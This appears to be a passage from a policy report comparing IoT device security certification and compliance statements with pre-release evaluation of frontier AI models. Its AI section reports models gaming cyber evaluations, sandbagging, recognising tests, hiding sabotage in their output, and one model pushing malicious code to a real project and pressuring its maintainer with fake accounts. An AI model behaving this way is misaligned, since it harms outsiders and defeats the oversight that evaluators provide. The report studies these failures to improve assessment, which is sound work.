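Reading forms and trying logins by hand is expensive, especially if a laboratory has to repeat the work for every new version. In *Automating IoT Security Standard Testing by Common Security Tools*, Kaksonen, Halunen and colleagues examined how much of the 2021 test method ordinary security software could carry out. They divided the method into 226 "test units", the smallest separate steps.

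| Type of test unit | Number | Could common tools do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the manufacturer's forms | 106 | Outside the study's focus |
| References to other tests | 14 | Left out to avoid double counting |
| Testing protection against network attacks | 56 | 29 with basic tools, 39 with advanced tools as well |
| Testing menus, manuals and the casing | 50 | Mostly manual, though special tools could help |

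The study's main figures, 52% with basic tools and 70% with advanced ones, are shares of the 56 units about network attacks. They come to about 13% and 17% of all 226 units, so the study doesn't show that software can do half of a full assessment. The result still matters because network attacks are the main danger for most connected products.

Basic tools scan for open connections, record traffic, and check whether common protocols use up-to-date encryption. Advanced tools take more work to set up and perform tasks such as intercepting connections, sending malformed data, guessing passwords or analysing source code. The other 17 network units need software written for the particular product, for example to send a tampered update and check whether the product refuses to install it.

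Kaksonen and colleagues tried the approach on sensors made by Ruuvi and the gateway that connects them to the internet. They wrote a program that reads the output of common tools and turns it into verdicts. It handled 23 of the 51 relevant units, or 45%, and they thought more tools could raise this to about 90%. They did not automate some checks, including the strength of the default password. They still had to run the tools by hand, and someone had to set up and use the product to create traffic to record.

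Automated tests can fail a device that meets the standard or pass one that doesn't. One unexpected network connection can make a device fail several tests at once, and an expert has to work out whether it is a vulnerability, a harmless change or a mistake in the testing software. Such mistakes may be common. Kaksonen and colleagues cite research on Java programs in which the tests themselves caused 31–53% of failures. Their own check for secret update channels could wrongly pass a device, because it looks for unknown traffic and would miss a channel hidden inside a connection the manufacturer had declared.

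Schöttle, Janetschek and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices*, suspect that the 52% and 70% figures are too optimistic for a whole product with its app and cloud services. They propose splitting an assessment into three stages: choosing the tests that suit the device, running them, and turning the results into a verdict. They consider it impractical to fully automate the second stage. Software could do all of the choosing if the product description and the list of tests were machine-readable. It might also produce the verdict, once people had agreed exactly which failures matter.

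Their plan also depends on a catalogue of tests that covers the whole range of consumer devices. Nobody has one yet, and new kinds of product will keep making any such catalogue incomplete. Someone also has to describe each device in enough detail for the software to choose suitable tests. Schöttle and colleagues want that description to include how sensitive the device's data is and how much harm a break-in could do, so that a door lock gets harder tests than a light bulb. This would be a reasonable improvement, but it would move the scheme away from a single baseline for all products.

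A newer approach is to test devices while they are in use. In *CERTIoT-6G*, Lempesis, Palmese and colleagues (2026) built a system that monitors devices from inside a 5G mobile network. It identifies a new device from its first 30 seconds of traffic, chooses suitable tests, records what the device sends, and carries out some controlled attacks. Experts still write the tests. The paper calls this continuous certification, but the system produces reports that a certifier could use and does not issue certificates.

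The researchers tried up to eight tests on each of three commercial products: a surveillance camera, a smart light and an environmental sensor. All three sent at least some data unencrypted. The light did worst, accepting a connection through a computer that was intercepting its traffic and obeying on and off commands that the researchers had recorded and replayed. The camera sent personal data without adequate protection. But none of the products had unnecessary network connections open, and the light, the only one with a login to attack, resisted password guessing.

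Three devices are far too few to judge the market. All four researchers are also affiliated with Mulini, whose cloud the system uses. The encryption test is crude because it fails a device that sends any data unencrypted, so a harmless request for the time could count the same as an unencrypted video feed. Lempesis and colleagues warn that watching a device too briefly can give a misleading result.

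Still, this kind of monitoring could catch a camera that stops encrypting its video after an update, which a laboratory test a year earlier could not. But neither monitoring from the mobile network nor testing in a laboratory could reveal the flawed program that generated the IPC 2000's passwords, because that program ran in the factory.

### What a pass leaves open

ETSI's *Conformance Testing* describes the purpose of such testing as finding out how far a single implementation meets a standard's individual requirements. A pass for the IPC 2000 would mean that one version of the camera met the provisions its manufacturer claimed, as far as the tester could tell with a basic level of effort. The camera could still have security flaws.

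The test method doesn't cover some flaws. Kaksonen and colleagues point out that testers review how a manufacturer monitors and fixes vulnerabilities, but no test requires them to look for any in the product's software. The method also covers the device's interactions with the phone app and the manufacturer's servers, but not the app or servers themselves. A camera could therefore pass even if a server fault let one customer watch another's video. When Kaksonen and colleagues tested the Ruuvi products, they added their own checks of the servers, the phone app's permissions and known flaws in the software components.

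Like the standard, the method leaves out sophisticated attacks. It also excludes invasive examination of the hardware and software, which keeps the cost down. But a buyer who sees that a product has passed a security test may wrongly assume that the test covered everything.

Even much more demanding evaluations miss serious flaws. The card terminals that Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson attacked with a paperclip had passed the payment industry's tests. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a software library from the chip maker Infineon produced weak encryption keys. The library used a shortcut that left a pattern in the keys, and for common key lengths an attacker could work out the secret part from it. Chips with the library had passed Common Criteria evaluations, and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards were affected. Like the passwords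 in the invented example, the keys were all different and looked random but came from far fewer possibilities than they should have.

There is little systematic evidence about how often consumer devices that pass tests against EN 303 645 later turn out to be vulnerable. Counting reported flaws wouldn't answer this, because popular products attract more researchers, and a manufacturer with a good reporting channel will hear about more of the flaws in its products. A fair study would have to examine similar products that have and haven't passed, using the same methods and effort.

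It is also unclear how often two laboratories would disagree about the same device. *Consumer IoT*, a guide from BSI, the German cyber security office, says results under ETSI's method are comparable because there are test cases for every provision. But BSI had to write its own additions to the method, and Kaksonen and colleagues warn that evaluators can reach different results when requirements are broad.

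Two testers might disagree on the password test. ETSI tells testers to reject passwords that are related "in an obvious way" to public information. If a manufacturer makes its passwords by hashing serial numbers, one tester might see no obvious link because the results look random, while another would reject them as guessable. The second tester is right, because ETSI also says to judge complexity by an attacker's chance of guessing the password with the information available to them. But reaching that answer takes some knowledge of cryptography, and ETSI leaves the requirements for testers' competence to each scheme.

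### What this kind of testing depends on

Engineers have long treated testability as needing its own rules. For example, a conformance procedure from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (1995), has a clause on "requirements for testability". Testing a consumer device depends on a fixed specimen, observable properties and repeatable results.

The laboratory needs to know exactly what it is testing. ETSI recommends using the latest software version, and a tester can record the version number, keep the device and re-examine it if someone disputes the result. The device's online services are harder to hold constant, because the manufacturer controls them and can change them during the assessment.

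Schöttle and colleagues say there is still no agreement on whether a certificate should cover a sensor, a whole device, or a device running a particular software version. Certifying one version is precise, but the certificate may be out of date after the next update, whereas a certificate for the whole device lasts longer but will soon cover software that nobody has tested.

The tester must be able to see, directly or through reliable evidence, whether the device meets the requirement. Open network connections and login pages that allow unlimited guesses are easy to detect. The method works less well for the manufacturer's internal processes. Five provisions, including the one on timely security updates, have only conceptual tests and rely partly on the manufacturer's confirmation that it has the necessary procedures. The IPC 2000's sample form records each confirmation only as "Yes".

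Another competent tester with the same camera and the same information should reach the same verdict. For this reason, ETSI requires laboratories to record the evidence behind their judgements. A scheme could go further and send several laboratories the same model of camera, with deliberate faults in some units. Medical and chemical laboratories already take part in such comparisons. The results would show which provisions need clearer wording and which laboratories need more training.

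The device also has to behave consistently, or two careful testers could get different results. Cameras meet this requirement fairly easily. If the IPC 2000 blocks the fourth password guess today, it will almost certainly do so tomorrow with the same software, whoever is typing and whatever they guess.

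## Testing a frontier model before release

Testers of frontier models can only partly rely on the model staying the same, its properties being observable and their results being repeatable. They also have no common test method comparable to ETSI's. By 2026, a thorough assessment before release had four parts.

### What an assessment consists of

Capability tests measure what a model can do. The tester sets tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and records which ones the model completes. UK AISI, the government's testing institute, reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it could do for someone who bypassed them.

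In safeguard tests, testers restore the model's protections and try to defeat them. They look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get forbidden help from a model despite its training and the developer's filters. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. A useful test therefore has to measure how much time and skill a jailbreak takes, as well as whether one is possible. For open-weight models, it also has to include retraining. The institute studied protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data, and found that the filtering worked but might not survive further training by a user.

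Conduct tests measure how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to cause harm. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research while helping with it. It found no confirmed sabotage, although the models often refused to do the work.

Outsiders may also review the developer's own evidence. Developers publish a "system card" with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the results, and some publish wider risk reports. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold, a disagreement that a pass-or-fail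 result would have hidden.

### Which version the tester examines

A cryptographic hash can identify a model's weights exactly, much as a version number identifies a camera's software. But a model's behaviour also depends on the developer's instructions, the filters around it, the tools available to it, and how much computing power it may use on an answer, so two customers using identical weights can get noticeably different products.

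Testers deliberately change a model's settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general release models. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but the result applies to a configuration that ordinary customers never get.

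Timing is another difficulty. UK AISI's sabotage tests included a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. A developer can keep training a model after handing over a snapshot, so a certificate for the snapshot might not describe the product on sale. Waiting for the final version avoids this, but Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing then comes too late to catch some of the worst risks. Staff may use a model inside the company long before release, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

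A certificate could deal with most of this by specifying the exact weights, instructions, filters, tools and computing budget, and by listing results from earlier versions separately. It would be longer than a camera's certificate, and a change to any of the specified items might require re-testing.

### What a low score means

Completing a simulated attack shows that a model is capable of it, but failing shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and budget it was given. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes an agent's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast AI seems to be advancing.

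Repeated attempts show why effort matters so much. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 40%, and with a hundred it is over 99%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the chance would usually rise more slowly. But a criminal who can tell when an attack has worked, and can make a hundred attempts, has a much more capable tool than the single attempt suggests.

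Unlike a camera, a model can also distort its own test scores. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer gets credit for a skill it may not have, so someone needs to read the transcripts as well as count the successes. A model can also deliberately do badly, which is called "sandbagging". The institute has compared ten methods of detecting it.

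Observation is harder in conduct tests. A tester who reads only a model's finished answers may miss what it was trying to do, so testers also read its "chain of thought", the working notes it writes before acting. Customers usually don't see these notes in full. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on tests in which a model resumed a task it had apparently already begun to sabotage. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it discussed sabotage in its notes but presented the work as harmless in its output in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two other Anthropic models. Outside assessors therefore need access to the notes, although even full notes may not accurately show why a model acted.

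### The July 2026 incident

An accident at UK AISI shows how much a model's behaviour can differ from its answers. In the July evaluation, the institute asked models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) records no real-world harm but calls the incident serious.

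Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet connection. They restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work just before the attack, edited to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With more evidence, the model more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but its attack rate did not fall. With sixteen such edits, it attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section ordering it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

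Mythos 5 could therefore have passed a test based on its answers to questions but failed a test of its behaviour. ETSI's conceptual tests have a similar weakness, but a tester can usually compare a camera with its description in an afternoon.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the problem was more widespread. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Anthropic's newer models did so much less often, in 1% of runs for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

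GPT-5.5's clean result is less reassuring than it looks, because when the model held back, its notes were mainly about practical obstacles. For most of the newer models, the main stated reason was harm or the limits of the task. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might have overcome the obstacles, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the rise among OpenAI's models. Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, scored 8%, but it often reached the limit on how much text it could handle, so a longer test might have given a higher figure.

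### Whether a second tester would agree

Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 frequently attacked in the recreated incident, but almost never did in the 100 challenges. The recreation started with a model about to submit malicious code, while in the challenges a model had failed at its task but still had to find an outside target and prepare an attack. Both are reasonable tests, so two competent laboratories could choose different ones and reach opposite verdicts.

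Small changes in the wording of the question also affected the results. Six of the seven models in the recreation frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models.

Chance adds further uncertainty, because a model may behave well a hundred times and badly the next. If a model misbehaves in a share q of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a rough upper limit on the true rate:

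q ≈ 3 ÷ n

A model that completes 300 test runs without misbehaving could still have a true misbehavior rate of about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks. This estimate assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, which is often the weakest part of the evidence.

Publishing the test would help other laboratories repeat it. ETSI can safely publish its device tests because a manufacturer that redesigns its camera to pass the password test ends up with a better password. But if a developer trains its model on published challenges, the model may handle only those challenges well. An AI scheme would therefore probably have to publish its methods but keep some of the tasks secret, sharing them only among approved laboratories.

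### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed some diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. This came to light in 2015, after researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model may also learn to behave differently in tests, without anyone intending it.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models attacked less but much more often raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. Both factors could have contributed, as they may have when researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert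 actions.

Models seem to be recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting that affect a choice. It found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much to discount the good results.

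Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra described the results from its tools as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it may have attacked because it believed that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, partly because models sometimes believe they are in a simulation when they aren't, as Mythos 5 did in July. If a model suspected a test, a bad result is still informative but a good result loses much of its value, which is a problem for certification because a certificate depends on good results.

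Disguising the test is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent in an isolated environment had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures. Even a perfect disguise might not be enough. The institute warned that its sabotage tests might miss a sophisticated model that acts only when it is confident of succeeding.

### Who could act as the laboratory

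Testing several versions, reading a model's notes and checking the company's monitoring all require much more access than a device laboratory gets. In autumn 2026, two developers began giving outsiders some of that access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

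On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each to work on an agreed subject. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own conduct tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had fallen short of the promise.

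The table compares these arrangements with an accredited device laboratory.

| | Accredited device laboratory | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Samples and forms, sometimes source code | Employee-like | Limited to an agreed subject |
| Publication | Reports to the manufacturer or the scheme, rarely to the public | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes, but OpenAI can request a delay |
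| Redaction | Seldom arises, because the evidence stays private | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Who can end the work | The manufacturer, by choosing another laboratory | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who checks the assessor | An accreditation body | No accreditation body | No accreditation body |

METR can tell the public more than a device laboratory usually can. A device laboratory's independence comes mainly from the accreditation body, which inspects its methods and staff under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 and can withdraw its approval. The standard also requires the laboratory to manage threats to its impartiality. Anthropic, by contrast, has set its own criteria for the evaluators who assess it. Its published criteria include expertise and having no equity in the company.

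Redaction can weaken a published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know they are relying on METR's judgement, but they can't check it. Device laboratories also keep their evidence private, but an accreditation inspector can ask to see it. An AI scheme could give a regulator the same right to see the unredacted assessment.

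Before the METR arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it would not amount to real oversight. METR has few staff, and Anthropic can revoke its access. METR disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence that it can resist pressure. But METR agreed that the risk was low, so the disagreement had little consequence for Anthropic. The arrangement would face a much harder test if METR found something that should delay a profitable release.

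Assessors can already check some of each other's work. UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the July incident on the same day, and UK AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for a third analysis. Similar checks could become routine for important results, at a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

### Trying to certify a real AI system

A certifier also needs a list of requirements. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, publishes one called the AI Assessment Catalogue. It is a long, detailed questionnaire on six subjects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

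Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, applied a certification catalogue to software from an art installation, a film whose story changes with the viewer's facial expression. A small neural network with 15,640 parameters classifies each face as angry, afraid, calm or surprised. The researchers examined only fairness and reliability, and could not certify either. Reliability needed more testing and documentation, and fairness needed much more work because nobody had defined which groups of people to compare or how to measure bias.

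The artists never meant to certify the installation, and its developers had moved on, so the failure doesn't show that a willing company would fail. Two other findings matter more for frontier AI. The catalogue requires a clearly defined application, so an assessor can't use it on a model alone. A bank's chatbot might qualify, but the general-purpose model behind it would not, because the questions about fairness and harm depend on who uses the system and for what. The catalogue also focuses on documents and doesn't require the assessor to examine code directly.

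In a follow-up, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the software to test and improve it. The rebuilt original was right about 54% of the time, but its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it treated all four emotions as equally likely. They presented this as a fault that a review of documents alone had missed. They may be right, but the rebuilt network had only about 1,700 parameters, roughly a ninth as many as the original, so the original may not have had the same fault.

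They then built a larger network and trained it on more varied pictures. Accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%, and they judged that the system met the catalogue's requirements for fairness and reliability. They were assessing their own work, so this verdict deserves some caution. If both figures describe the same pictures, the new network is also overconfident, because a well-calibrated system's confidence would roughly match its accuracy. It was right for only 46% of people aged 70 and over. The researchers accepted this because older people were not the installation's main audience, but said the problem would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses.

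They did not examine the other four subjects or test a commercial product. They also could not show that the system complied with the EU AI Act, because the harmonised standards were unfinished and the catalogue is not a legal conformity procedure. If a four-emotion classifier raises this many difficulties, a certificate covering everything a frontier model might do is a long way off.

### Which claims an assessor could certify today

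An assessor could certify a fairly narrow set of facts. It could confirm that it tested a model with particular weights and settings, and report the tests, the budget and the results. It could certify that a model has a dangerous ability, because a success proves it once the assessor has read the transcript and ruled out cheating. It could also check the developer's practices, for example whether the company encrypts its weights, runs a channel for reporting flaws, and carried out the tests it promised. These checks on practices are closest to the device baseline. The certificate should also state what access the assessor had and what the developer redacted.

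Nobody can yet certify that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards will withstand a determined attacker, or that it will behave well when it treats its actions as real. An assessor can't certify that the overall risk is acceptable either, because that depends partly on how much risk society will accept. Developers can only argue for these claims, and some arguments are much stronger than others. Suppose a model fails every task in a cyber-attack test. The argument that it is too weak to help criminals is stronger if it also fails with ten times the computing budget and after specialists have trained it on similar tasks.

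UK AISI defines a "safety case" as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. An assessor could certify the test results in a safety case, then give a signed opinion on the rest of the argument, with reasons and a level of confidence. METR came close to this in its review of Anthropic's risk report, accepting the main conclusion but disputing a step the company had relied on. A regulator can act on such an opinion but should not let the developer advertise it as a certificate of safety.

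## Telling buyers and regulators: statements of compliance and labels

Under device rules, buyers and regulators learn the result of a product check from two kinds of document. A declaration, such as the UK's statement of compliance, makes a company legally answerable for what it claims. It can be useful even if no shopper reads it, because the regulator can. A label is meant to influence what people buy, so it achieves little if shoppers ignore it, unless manufacturers improve their products to qualify for it.

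### What the UK statement contains

*The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* Regulations list the minimum contents of a statement of compliance in Schedule 4. The statement must identify the product by type and batch, give the name and address of each manufacturer, and state that the manufacturer prepared it or had someone else do so. It must declare that the manufacturer, in its opinion, has met the security requirements or the conditions for deemed compliance. It must also give the defined support period, the signature, name and job of the person signing, and the place and date. A manufacturer that relies on a technical standard must add the standard's number, version and date.

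The information in a statement of compliance is not evidence that the product complies. Section 9 of the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* lets ministers require manufacturers to take particular steps before signing a statement, or to publish it. The Regulations impose neither requirement, so anyone who wants to compare statements has to search company websites.

The reference to the manufacturer's opinion also makes a statement hard to prove false. A company that wrongly but honestly believed its camera's passwords were random has reported its opinion accurately. But the Act separately requires the manufacturer to meet the password rule, whatever it believed. The statement mainly puts a company's name and a date on the claim, and makes somebody decide whether to sign.

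The manufacturer must keep a copy of the statement of compliance for ten years from the date of issue, or for the whole support period if that is longer. Most cheap devices will have been thrown away by then, but an investigator could still find out what the company claimed.

The Act requires the statement to "accompany" the product but defines neither "accompany" nor "document", so the UK Government guidance leaves the method to each business. Raymarine's *PSTI Compliance* page, for example, sends buyers to a website where they enter a model name or number to get the statement. This is cheaper than reprinting boxes and lets the company correct mistakes. But a court might have to decide whether a document on a website accompanies a product in a box. And although the company must keep a copy of the statement, it doesn't have to keep it online.

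### Two published statements

Schneider Electric's *UK PSTI Statement of Compliance* (2026) covers five heating controls in its Digistat range. Versuni's *PSTI Compliance Statement* (2026), dated five days later, covers all of the household appliance company's connectable products.

| Schedule 4 item | Schneider Electric | Versuni |
|---|---|---|
| Product type and batch | Five products, with part numbers and circuit board versions | "All Connectable Products" |
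| Manufacturer | Name and address in Plymouth | Name only |
| Claim | Conformity, in its "reasonable opinion" | Compliance, stated as fact |
| Support period | Until 31 August 2026 | At least 60 months after introduction and 30 months after the last production date |
| Signatory | Name and job title | Name and job title |
| Place and date | Grenoble, 4 February 2026 | Revision dated 9 February 2026, no place |

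An owner can't work out from this document when updates will end, because it doesn't give the dates when the product was introduced and when production stopped. Versuni may supply the missing details with each product.

A reader of Schneider's statement can check the part numbers against the product, look up the manufacturer's registered address, and contact a named vice president. The statement doesn't show what anyone tested, which software the controls were running, or whether they use a password. It cites the Regulations but no technical standard, so it doesn't identify a test method either.

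UK law defines the support period as a minimum, but Schneider commits to updates "up to and no further than" 31 August 2026, which sounds like a maximum. Schneider adds that the date may change in unforeseen circumstances, such as critical components becoming obsolete. The Regulations don't allow a manufacturer to shorten a published support period and make no exception for obsolete parts, so this clause probably wouldn't protect Schneider if it stopped updates early.

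The commitment also ended less than seven months after the date on the statement. Someone who bought one of these controls from old stock in September 2026 could have received a valid statement but no promise of further updates. Even if Schneider had extended the period, the old statement could still have shown the August date, because Schedule 4 requires the period that was correct when the manufacturer first supplied the product. Buyers can check the manufacturer's website for the current date.

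### Four labels

Labels leave out nearly all of this detail so that a shopper can take them in at a glance.

| Label | What the buyer sees | What it tells them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme | One to four asterisks | How much assessment the product has had | More than 800 products labelled by October 2025 |
| Japan's JC-STAR | A star level | At STAR-1, the maker declares that the product meets a common minimum | Launched in March 2025 |
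| Australia's Security Labelling Scheme for Smart Devices | A rating out of 4 | Level 1 matches the legal minimum; Level 4 includes penetration testing | Pilot due to start in October 2026 |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | A mark and a QR code | The product meets the programme's requirements | Not yet in shops |

Australia has combined the statement of compliance with the label. Since March 2026, its law has required manufacturers to follow rules much like the UK's on passwords, vulnerability reports and support periods, and to supply a statement of compliance. Information Age's *Smart devices get cyber safety rating* (2026) reports that the new label will count as that statement. The label's first supporters include the telecoms company Telstra and the appliance maker Electrolux, but none of the technology giants.

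The Australian rating could put some manufacturers off. A product that does everything the law requires earns one out of four, which looks like a bad mark, so its maker may prefer to supply a statement of compliance without the label. Shoppers would then find it hard to tell whether an unlabelled camera is less secure or its maker didn't apply. Any voluntary graded label has this problem unless most of the market joins.

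The American label has had far more trouble. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the voluntary programme in March 2024 and chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead it. In June 2025 the agency paused the programme because of concerns about UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). UL stepped down that December. The FCC has conditionally approved 11 organisations to administer labels (FCC, 2026), and in April 2026 it chose the ioXt Alliance to replace UL as leader (FCC, 2026).

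The rules are still unfinished. The FCC released further proposals on 27 October 2026, and *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) gives 23 December as the deadline for comments. The QR code would link to information such as the support period and how to set up the device safely. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products. DiMolfetta (2026), in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*, reported that Commissioner Olivia Trusty now leads the rollout. Even if products reach shoppers within a year, as she hopes, the first labels will appear more than three years after the FCC created the programme.

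The delay had little to do with the technical requirements. An AI label run by a private body could stall in the same way, since people would certainly ask who owns that body and which countries it works in.

### When a foreign label replaces the UK statement

Since 4 December 2025, manufacturers have not needed a UK statement of compliance for a product that has a current Japanese STAR-1 label or a Singaporean label at any level. The amending Regulations also treat the manufacturer of such a product as having met all three UK security duties. The UK's agreement with Singapore took effect on 1 January 2026.

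This kind of deemed compliance is stronger than the kind based on a standard. A manufacturer that relies on EN 303 645 must comply with the relevant provisions, but one that relies on a label only has to hold the label. Suppose Singapore mistakenly labelled a camera with a shared default password. On a plain reading, UK law would treat the camera as meeting the password rule until the label expired or Singapore withdrew it. The regulator would also have no UK statement with a named signatory.

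The standard-based route also requires the manufacturer to apply the ETSI provisions to all the hardware and software that UK law covers, which can include a phone app or an online service. The label route has no such wording, so if a foreign assessment covered only the device, the app might miss a check that the UK rules would otherwise have required.

The government considers the risk small because both labels build on the same standard as the UK rules. MPs asked the minister, Kanishka Narayan, how the government had determined that the schemes were equivalent. Parallel Parliament's *Draft Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2025) records that he cited the maturity of the standards and how long the two countries had used them. That was a reasonable answer for Singapore, but Japan's scheme was less than eight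 months old. He also said that small businesses expected the change to open export markets, but he had no figure for the benefit.

The UK gives more recognition than it receives. British law accepts the foreign labels automatically, while a product that complies with UK law gets only a simplified application for Singapore's Level 1 label, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. In Japan, UK manufacturers get "accelerated access" to STAR-1, according to the British government's trade notice *Mutual recognition agreement with Japan and Singapore to simplify compliance* (2025). The difference makes sense because Singapore has reviewed evidence for every label, whereas a British manufacturer may have only its own signed statement of compliance.

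Mutual recognition therefore needs more than a shared standard. Each country has to trust the other's checks, learn quickly when a label lapses, and be able to act when it thinks the other made a mistake. The other country's scheme also has to survive. Finland, Singapore's first partner, closed its own label on 31 July 2025. Singapore has since added more partners, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026) identifies Japan as the fifth, from 1 June 2026.

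Recognising other countries' assessments could save even more work for frontier AI than for consumer devices, because developers often release the same model in many countries at once and thorough testing takes weeks of privileged access. But countries don't yet share a standard for this testing, and one assessor's mistake would affect every country that accepted the result. A country that recognises foreign AI assessments should at least keep the power to reject one for a particular model.

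### Whether labels change what people buy

In experiments, people seem to value security when a label shows it to them. Emami-Naeini, Dixon and colleagues interviewed 24 buyers of smart devices for *Exploring How Privacy and Security Factor into IoT Device Purchase Behavior* (2019). Most said they would pay a premium of about 10–30% for a device that protected them better. But people may not pay what they say they would, and 24 people is a very small sample.

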